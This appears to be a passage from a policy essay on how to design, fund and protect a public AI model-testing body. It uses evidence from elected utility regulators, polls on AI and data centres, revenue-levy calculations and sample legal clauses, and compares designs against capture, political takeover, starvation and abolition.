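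Testing for hidden dangers in AI models meets all three main conditions for insulation. The question is technical, a good test is expensive, and the public may not learn for years that a test missed something. The expense also matters because officials who would lose their posts for acting on an unwelcome result have less reason to pay for the test and more reason to pay for an opinion poll. The decision whether to allow a technology at all is closer to the decision to go to war, and under Maskin and Tirole's reasoning, it should be left to elected politicians.

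Maskin and Tirole also discuss independent evaluators, such as the US Government Accountability Office. An evaluator doesn't make decisions, but it makes voters more likely to learn in time how well politicians have decided. They suggest that evaluators should not depend on voters, since evaluators might then pander too. An AI testing centre that publishes its results and leaves decisions to others fits this description closely.

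The forms of public stake would therefore have different effects. A payout gives officials more reason to fear displeasing voters but gives voters no information about a test. A public advocate or ombudsman who can read the testers' drafts makes mistakes more likely to be discovered, which is what makes accountability useful in the model.

The model omits two difficulties that matter for AI. Its officials always know the right answer once they investigate, but AI testers often have to guess what their results mean. Its insulated officials are also certain to keep their posts, which recent directors of the American testing centre were not.

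### Regulators who have to win elections

Eleven American states elected the officials who set electricity prices in 2020, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Should Governors or Voters Select Utility Commissioners?* (2020). Other states appoint them, so researchers can compare the two groups.

The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate published the best-known comparison of elected and appointed electricity commissioners in 2003. They argued that a governor who appoints commissioners can please the electricity companies without losing many votes, because most people choose a governor for other reasons. When commissioners have their own election, voters can punish them for high bills. Besley reports that in 40 states that kept the same system from 1960 to 1997, households paid about $60 a year less (in 1992 prices, or roughly $140 now) where voters elected the commissioners,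 after allowing for costs and other differences between states.

States did not choose their systems at random, so the difference may have another cause. *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies* (Guerriero, 2006) accounted for why states adopt elections. Electing judges, who review regulators' decisions, then still seemed to affect prices, but electing regulators did not. The paper also found that states tend to choose elections where regulators are less likely to squeeze companies that have already paid for their power plants. If so, elections exist mainly where they do the least damage, and electing an AI regulator might do more.

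Lower prices are also ambiguous. They could mean that elected regulators resist capture, as *Do elections prevent regulatory capture?*, a University of Missouri paper on electricity and gas prices, cautiously concludes. They could also mean that regulators please current voters by leaving too little money for future power lines. *How Politics Influences the Energy Pricing Decisions of Elected Public Utilities Commissioners*, a study of Arizona's elected commission, gives some support to both readings. The commissioners set prices that favour consumers when citizens complain more, which could be good service. But they also do so when inflation rises, even though inflation normally increases a company's costs. This is easier to explain by the commissioners' need for votes.

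Underinvestment is the harm that voters would take longest to notice. Lim and Yurukoglu (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation*, found that American electricity companies invest too little in equipment that would reduce power cuts. Once a company has built a line, it can't take it back, and a later regulator may refuse to let it charge enough to cover the cost. Companies that expect this build less. In the plain-language version, Microeconomic Insights' *Infrastructure investment and regulation*, the researchers ask why firms should trust politicians' promises if citizens can't.

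Lim and Yurukoglu compared regulators by political leaning and did not test whether elections make the problem worse. In more conservative states, regulators allowed companies higher returns, which encouraged investment but also made managers careless, so more electricity was lost between the power station and the customer. Even a regulator fully insulated from politics would face that trade-off.

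The evidence on pollution is weaker. *A fractured climate?* reports that between 1997 and 2005, the annual percentage change in carbon dioxide emissions was nearly three times as large in states with elected commissioners as in other states. This is consistent with the idea that elected regulators neglect harms that don't appear on a bill. But population growth may explain some of the difference, since Arizona and Georgia, which both elect their commissioners, grew quickly in those years.

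New Mexico's voters decided in 2020 to stop electing their commissioners, and the governor has appointed them since 2023. The Rio Grande Foundation (2024), a think tank that favoured appointment, complained that elected commissioners had too often been "unqualified and ill-suited for the job". In November 2025, Georgia's voters, who still elect theirs, replaced two Republican commissioners with Democrats by wide margins after a campaign about rising bills and data centres' electricity use.

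These studies suggest that elected regulators pay more attention to what voters can see. For electricity this is partly an advantage, because households see the price every month. People who use AI systems get no regular sign of how well anyone has tested those systems, so attention to what voters can see would be less useful in AI oversight.

### What Americans want from AI oversight

Large majorities of Americans want more regulation of AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a national survey of 2,980 people from October 2026. In it, 76% said the government was doing "too little" to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of daily AI users. People can answer "too little" without accepting a trade-off, but most also favour rules when a question includes one. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government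 to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

In a September 2026 poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). "Human control" could mean preventing a system from escaping its developers or having a person check decisions about loans. An oversight body would need very different staff for those two jobs.

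ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports more detailed results from another October poll on whether the growth of AI carried a "high risk" of various consequences.

| Possible consequence | "High risk" | Would a model-testing body look for it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Yes |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% | No |
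| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | Rarely |
| More economic inequality | 54% | No |
| Human extinction | 33% | Yes, some possible causes |

The public's most common fear is therefore one that the American testing centre exists to investigate. This suggests that voters also care about harms they have not yet seen. The share of Americans who see a high risk of extinction is also large, at a third, though it depends partly on party (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). The next three fears on the list are mostly matters for labour, education and tax policy. A testing body that took them on would need many more staff or have to test less.

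Fears that people report in a poll may not affect how they vote, but data centres were an AI issue that did influence votes in November 2026. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans already opposed an AI data centre in their own area that spring, 48% of them strongly. About two-thirds also opposed new data centres anywhere in the country in the ABC News poll, so the opposition doesn't seem to be only about building near people's homes.

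Electricity bills were a large part of this. Barrett (2026), in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, describes power bills as an issue that voters themselves put on the ballot. Few ballots included a direct question on data centres, but Democrats with hard-line positions on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Democrats also did well in races where data centres mattered less, so it is unclear how many votes the issue changed.

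Harm to children has influenced legislators more than it has visibly affected elections. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to restrict state AI laws, after opponents warned that the plan would remove protections for children online. State legislators have since let families sue over chatbots.

Anger over data centres would not necessarily help an oversight body. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres softened when companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage. This suggests that many people want conditions more than a ban, which counts against the fear that a mobilised public would accept only a ban. But a company could satisfy these voters by meeting such conditions, for example by paying for a power line, and they would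 then have no reason to object if the government stopped testing models. A shortage of data centres might slow AI down, but it wouldn't help anyone identify dangerous models.

People who want more regulation also distrust those who would provide it. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. On AI in general, 39% of adults in Labow's poll trusted neither party to do a good job. An oversight body visibly independent of both might benefit from this distrust, but one that voters saw as part of the government would have few supporters when its budget was decided.

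### When the public was ahead of officials

Officials have sometimes dismissed public complaints that turned out to be right. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from a local river to save money. Residents soon complained about its colour and smell and about rashes, but officials insisted that the water was safe. In October a General Motors factory stopped using it because it was corroding engine parts. In September 2015, 17 months after the switch, outside scientists showed that the water contained dangerous amounts of lead, and a local paediatrician showed that more children had high levels of lead in their blood. The city returned to its previous supply the next month.

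The residents could tell from their discoloured water that something was wrong, but experts outside the government identified the lead. A dangerous ability hidden in an AI model may produce no such visible sign. The public can still help if employees or independent researchers can raise the alarm and people support them.

AIDS activists went further and challenged the experts on their own subject. In October 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand quicker access to new drugs. Some of them learned enough about clinical trials to propose better ones, and scientists came to accept several of their ideas. The agency introduced faster procedures, including accelerated approval in 1992, and people with HIV got effective treatments sooner. Accelerated approval corrected the agency's excessive caution, but it also gave a later group of patients a way to press for eteplirsen, which officials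 approved through that procedure on much thinner evidence.

Anyone who dismissed chatbots as a distraction from serious AI risks would have missed a real danger to children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. Two months later, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

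The public may also have seen the need to slow AI down before industry leaders did. In a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development. By September 2026, Ortutay and Sanders note, leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Their agreement makes it harder to argue that people want AI slowed only because they don't understand it, though it doesn't prove the public right, and many people in 2023 may have been thinking of jobs.

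### The case for insulation and the case for public support

Critics of a public stake expect a mobilised public to push a technical body to focus on harms with identifiable victims, or to ban whatever people fear most. The body would then spend its limited money on chatbots and data centres instead of testing whether models could help people make biological weapons. The drug regulators in James Q. Wilson's collection had a similar bias towards visible victims. Officials could also learn to report danger whenever the public expects it, since they would get no credit for clearing an unpopular model.

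Defenders of a public stake reply that critics are comparing it with an insulated expert body that doesn't exist. Large majorities already wanted AI rules in 2025, but the American testing centre still lost directors and ran short of money, and it was members of Congress who asked about its missing reports. Israel's commissioner for future generations was closer to the critics' ideal, and legislators abolished the post with little public protest.

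The earlier example shows how much this reply depends on a body's chance of survival. Suppose a body that panders is sure to survive, while an insulated one may not last until the second decision, which will be wrong without it. If 80% of officials share the public's aims and the public's hunch is right 60% of the time, the insulated body does better only if it has more than a 75% chance of surviving. These assumptions favour the defenders, because abolishing a body rarely makes every later decision wrong, and popular bodies sometimes lose their funding too. Critics who accept the calculation would still have to show that AI testing bodies are reasonably safe without public support, and the American centre's record since 2025 doesn't support that claim.

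The two sides could test their claims against the records of oversight bodies. Critics would have good evidence if a body moved testers from weapons to chatbots after a scandal, even though its legal duties and its knowledge of both risks hadn't changed. Less thorough testing of dangers that don't make the news would also support their case. Defenders would need to show that bodies with an active constituency keep their money and staff after a change of government, while similar bodies without one lose theirs. They would also need to show that the protected bodies still carry out tests, because a popular body that had stopped testing would confirm the critics' fears.

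A particularly useful sign would be how a body handles findings its supporters dislike. The critics would have much less to worry about if a publicly backed AI testing centre cleared a model that most people feared, or found a serious danger in one that millions enjoyed using, and kept its funding after publishing the results.

Elected officials already enforce some AI laws, so part of this evidence may be available soon. Researchers could check whether the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois bring more cases shortly before elections, and whether they pursue chatbot companies but ignore failures to report incidents. Such a pattern would not by itself show that electoral pressure distorts enforcement, because a case with an injured child is also easier to prove than one about a disaster that hasn't happened.

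## Designs for an AI oversight body, tested against four threats

Legislators who set up an AI oversight body in the next few years will have to choose its design before researchers can compare records like these. A hypothetical national body in the United States has $100 million a year, the sum Representative Jay Obernolte proposed for the American testing centre and then withdrew. Congress votes on its budget each year, and the president can dismiss its head at will. By law, it must test leading models for dangerous abilities and publish the results.

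Congress could give the public a stake in this body in four ways. With a payout, every resident would receive a yearly cheque for as long as the body exists. A right to sue would let residents ask a court to order an overdue test or report. A complaints office would investigate the body at anyone's request. Its 20 staff would cost about $4 million a year, assuming $200,000 each. A funded advocate would employ the 15 security-cleared specialists described earlier, for $6 million.

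### Twenty-nine cents a person

The body's budget comes to about 29 cents for each of 340 million people, which is too little for anyone to miss. Paying each person $100 would cost $34 billion a year, or 340 times the budget. Even a $1 payout would cost more than three times the budget. The money would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from fines on AI developers and a levy on their revenue.

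Fines would raise very little per person. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Obernolte's bill of July 2026, caps fines at $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. A developer that broke one rule for an entire year would owe up to $365 million, or $1.07 a person. Paying everyone $100 would take 93 such violations. The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend a dangerous model. The maximum fine for defying that order is $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so a year of defiance would raise less than $11 a person.

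A levy raises more, though how much depends on what counts as revenue. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year. Its "run rate" was $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic calculates that figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscriptions, so one strong month raises it considerably.

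OpenAI's annualized revenue is $50 billion, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of some sales like this. Its revenue would be about $70 billion if it used Anthropic's method.

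The two companies' combined revenue is therefore about $118 billion on the low estimate and $151 billion on the high one. The table shows how much a levy on that revenue would raise.

| Levy rate | Yearly yield on $118 billion | Per person | Per person on $151 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $118 million | 35 cents | 44 cents |
| 1% | $1.2 billion | $3.50 | $4.40 |
| 5% | $5.9 billion | $17 | $22 |
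| 10% | $11.8 billion | $35 | $44 |
| 29% | $34 billion | $100 | $129 |

A levy of less than 0.1% of the two companies' revenue would pay for the oversight body, but a $100 payout would take more than a quarter of that revenue. Even a 5% levy would have taken $578 million of Anthropic's $974 million operating profit in the second quarter and added $848 million to its $567 million operating loss in the third.

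These figures leave out Google, Meta and other developers that earn most of their money outside AI. Including them would lower the rate needed, but officials would have to decide how much of an advertising or search business counts as AI. They would also have to choose one way to count sales made through cloud companies. At a rate of 1%, that choice changes OpenAI's bill by $200 million a year, twice the oversight body's budget.

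### A payout that grows with the industry

AI revenue has grown so fast that a levy could eventually support a large payout at a lower rate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. A 5% levy would have been worth $4.40 a person at the start of the year and $15.40 in August. The levy would be worth $100 a person once revenue reached $680 billion, nearly six times the cautious figure. That would take less than two years if revenue tripled every year, but more than four if it grew by 50% a year.

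Recipients would then want AI companies to sell as much as possible. If a safety delay cut revenue by a tenth, a $100 payout would fall by $10, the same loss as with a 5% public share in the companies. Revenue may also grow more slowly than recipients expect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's sales were still rising, but less quickly, and Ehsan notes that Anthropic warns in its filing of a possibly sharp slowdown in its run rate.

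Congress could protect recipients from a bad year by paying a five-year average, as Alaska once did. But when revenue triples every year, a five-year average is only 30% of the latest year's figure, so the payout would start much smaller. Alternatively, Congress could fix the payment at $100 and adjust the levy to cover it. Recipients would no longer have a direct interest in the companies' sales, but if revenue fell by a third, the levy rate would have to rise from 29% to 43% when the companies could least afford it.

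### How regulators secure their money

A levy that funds only the oversight body avoids most of these problems. American regulators already raise money from the companies they oversee, with mixed effects on their independence.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. The fees therefore save taxpayers money but don't protect the commission from being starved of funds. Drug companies pay for most of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines. The agency negotiates its performance goals with the companies before Congress renews the fees every five years, which gives the industry regular influence over how the agency works. But the agency can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum. This gives legislators a reason not to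 cut too deeply, because the agency would lose the companies' money as well.

Bank regulators depend least on the yearly vote on funding. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency relies on assessments, regular charges based mainly on a bank's size. But a bank can sometimes switch regulators by changing its type of licence, and the old regulator then loses the income. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, got at least an eighth of its revenue from Washington Mutual in the years before that bank failed in 2008. A Senate investigation found that the office had been far too deferential to the bank, and Congress abolished the office in 2010.

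An AI levy would depend far more on its largest payer. On the cautious figures, Anthropic would pay 58% of a levy on the two companies. If the body's budget rose and fell with the levy, a test that hurt Anthropic's sales would also reduce the body's funding. A fixed budget would prevent this. The government would keep any surplus from the levy and cover any shortfall.

An endowment would end the dependence on current sales. If the endowment could safely spend 4% of its value each year, it would need to hold $2.5 billion, which a one-time levy of about 2% of a year's revenue could raise. Britain set up Nesta, a fund for innovation, with £250 million of lottery money in 1998 and later moved the money to an independent charity. But Nesta doesn't regulate anyone, so few companies have a reason to want it defunded.

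A $2.5 billion endowment would also tempt legislators to raid it, and the money wouldn't prevent a political takeover. In March 2025 the Trump administration replaced the leadership of the US Institute of Peace, which Congress had set up as an independent body, and transferred its headquarters to another agency free of charge. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the next month.

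### What American proposals say about money and access

Several proposals from 2026 would let the industry pay for AI oversight. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

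Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare companies that pay their own evaluators with the banks that paid for credit ratings of their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can develop conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. They also want companies to commit to several years of funding and access in a single agreement, so that they can't quietly withdraw either one. Developers now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements.

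The FRONTIER Act would provide much stronger access. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the government. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, and would have to report at least every six months. A developer could impose security rules, but the verifier would have to disclose any important limits on its access.

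The bill does less for the government office in charge. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of a public register of large developers, so the office would need money from Congress for everything else. The Commerce Secretary would appoint an under secretary to lead it. The verifiers would have a steadier income than the office, but each would depend on a client that could hire a different verifier.

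The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes addressing this problem by having a federal clearinghouse assign auditors to developers. Companies would pay into the scheme through an opt-in fee. Voluntary participation would make the scheme easier to start, but it would also let a developer that expected a bad result stay out.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing federal examiners inside AI companies, with full access to models and facilities. The plan doesn't specify who would pay them. Examiners who spend years with one developer would know its systems well, but they would also have the close, repeated contact that Ayres and Braithwaite associate with capture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, limits how long they can stay at one site.

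Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are still drafting a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes outside checks and emergency powers, and would let states adopt stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act would instead override much of California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on catastrophic AI risk, though state attorneys general could help enforce the federal law. If Congress overrode the state laws and then weakened the federal office, fewer state protections would remain.

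### Four designs against four threats

Suppose a new president appoints a head of the oversight body who decides not to publish a damning report, due on 1 June, on a popular model. A payout would not help, because the cheques would go out in October whether or not the report was published. With a right to sue, a resident could get a court order for the report, perhaps by the end of the year. A complaints office would recommend publication, but the head could refuse. The advocate would publish an objection by a fixed date, unless the president had already withdrawn the staff's security clearances.

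Informal pressure is harder to counter. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes testers reporting informally to a White House office. Under that arrangement no deadline passes, so a court has nothing to enforce. An advocate who could compare drafts might notice that findings had changed, and an employee might tell the complaints office why.

The table rates each design by itself. It assumes that the payout is $100 and that people have received it long enough to expect it.

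| Design | Industry capture | Political takeover | Starvation | Abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | Little help: recipients can't tell a weak test from a good one, and a levy gives them an interest in sales | Little help: payments continue under a compliant head | Little help: the government can dismiss testers and keep paying | Some help: voters would notice the last cheque |
| Right to sue | Some help: a court can order a missing report, but not a better test | Strong help if a deadline passes, since the order binds any head; none against informal pressure | Little help: judges can't add money, and lawsuits take up staff time | Little help: Congress can repeal the duty and the right together |
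| Complaints office | Some help: staff can report softened findings, and investigators can read the drafts | Some help if the legislature appoints its head; little if the department does | Little help: it can only recommend a bigger budget | Little help: the same law could close both |
| Funded advocate | Strong help: specialists can challenge a weak test before publication | Some help: they can expose interference, but need clearances from the executive | Some help: they can list the tests the body skipped and lobby for money | Some help: an organised group would fight closure, but could close too |

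The payout's only real advantage is against abolition, and it costs more than 5,000 times as much as the advocate. Abolition is also the most conspicuous of the four threats, so a government would be least likely to choose it if voters were watching. None of the designs protects strongly against starvation, which has been the best documented threat to the American centre, so the law that creates the body would have to deal with it directly.

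### Sample clauses and ways round them

The protection each design gives in practice would depend on the wording of that law. The clauses below are in plain language, and each has at least one likely way around it.

> The body shall test every leading model within 60 days of its first use and publish the results within 30 days of the test.

A developer could avoid this duty by keeping its model just below the size the law counts as "leading", or officials could exempt more models by raising that threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. A safer law would let officials lower the thresholds and leave increases to Congress. "First use" should include use inside the company, which the FRONTIER Act also covers. Otherwise, a developer could run a dangerous model for months before the countdown to the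 deadline began.

> If a report is more than 14 days late, any resident may ask a court to order its publication. The court shall rule within 30 days. If the resident wins, the body shall pay the legal costs.

The easiest way to get round a deadline for publishing test reports is to publish a nearly empty one on time. To prevent this, the law could list what every report must contain, such as the model's name, the dangers tested, the results and the name of anyone who overruled the testers. A judge could then check that each item was included without deciding whether the tests were good enough. Disputes over whether reviews were good enough have caused a lot of litigation over housing in California. Officials could still black out the results for security reasons, so a judge would need to see the full version. Even if the law let any resident sue over a late report, a resident suing in federal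 court would need to show some harm from the delay.

> The body shall receive at least $100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, from a levy on developers, without a yearly vote. Any money unspent at the end of the year shall go to independent laboratories to carry out the body's overdue tests.

In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. But a later Congress could lower the minimum in a large budget bill, as Congress lowered the bureau's maximum in 2025. The rule on unspent money is meant to stop a hostile head from weakening the body by refusing to hire, but the head might spend the money on something useless instead.

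Inflation is also a poor guide to what testing will cost. At the start of 2026, $100 million was 0.33% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate, and by August it was less than 0.1%. A minimum of $4 million per model tested would track testing costs better, and would come to $100 million for 25 models and $200 million for 50.

> The leaders of both parties in Congress shall jointly appoint an advocate for a single seven-year term. The advocate may read everything the body reads and shall publish any objection within 30 days of a report.

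Party leaders could fail to agree and leave the post empty, as Israel's legislators did with their commissioner for future generations. To prevent a vacancy, the law could let the previous advocate's deputy serve until the leaders chose someone. The president could also deny the advocate a security clearance, and courts have been reluctant to review such denials.

### Combining the designs

If only the advocate could sue, developers could not use lawsuits to delay a rival's release, and people worried about chatbots could not use them to draw testers away from weapons risks. But if a company won over the advocate, nobody else could sue. To guard against this, residents could regain the right to sue if the advocate had done nothing for 90 days after a missed deadline.

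But an advocate appointed by Congress probably could not bring these cases. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officials appointed by Congress can't sue to enforce federal law on the public's behalf. A president who appointed the advocate could probably also dismiss them. A private non-profit might avoid both problems. The levy could pay for its work, and it could sue on behalf of members harmed by a missing report. State attorneys general could also bring such cases, since they don't answer to the president and states can establish standing more easily.

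If the payout's only purpose were to give residents standing, it could go to far fewer people. Suppose the government chose 10,000 residents by lot each year and paid each $100, stopping the payments whenever a report was overdue. The payments would cost $1 million a year and would not give the whole country an interest in AI companies' sales. But the scheme would not solve the problem of worthless reports, and 10,000 people are too few to worry politicians.

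If everyone received a payout, the advocate could enclose a page with each cheque listing the tests the body had completed and those it had missed, so that recipients would connect the money with the testing. Canadians rarely connected their carbon rebate with the policy behind it. But an advocate who could write to every household would be tempted to alarm people, especially when the office's own budget was under discussion. To guard against this, the law could limit the page to a list of tests, dates and results.

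Linking the complaints office to the advocate would help with dangers without visible victims. An employee who knew that a manager had removed a result could tell the complaints office, and the advocate's specialists could then examine the data. Current proposals give the public less attention. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary must review every safety report from a developer but only "may" review one from a member of the public. An earlier draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte offers AI company employees who suffer retaliation twice their lost pay, but it wouldn't cover the government's own testers.

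The complaints office's 20 staff could still spend all their time on letters about chatbots unless the law reserved some staff for employees' reports. The complaints office, the advocate and the payments to 10,000 residents would together cost $11 million a year. A levy of 0.094% on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would cover all three as well as the oversight body's full $100 million budget.
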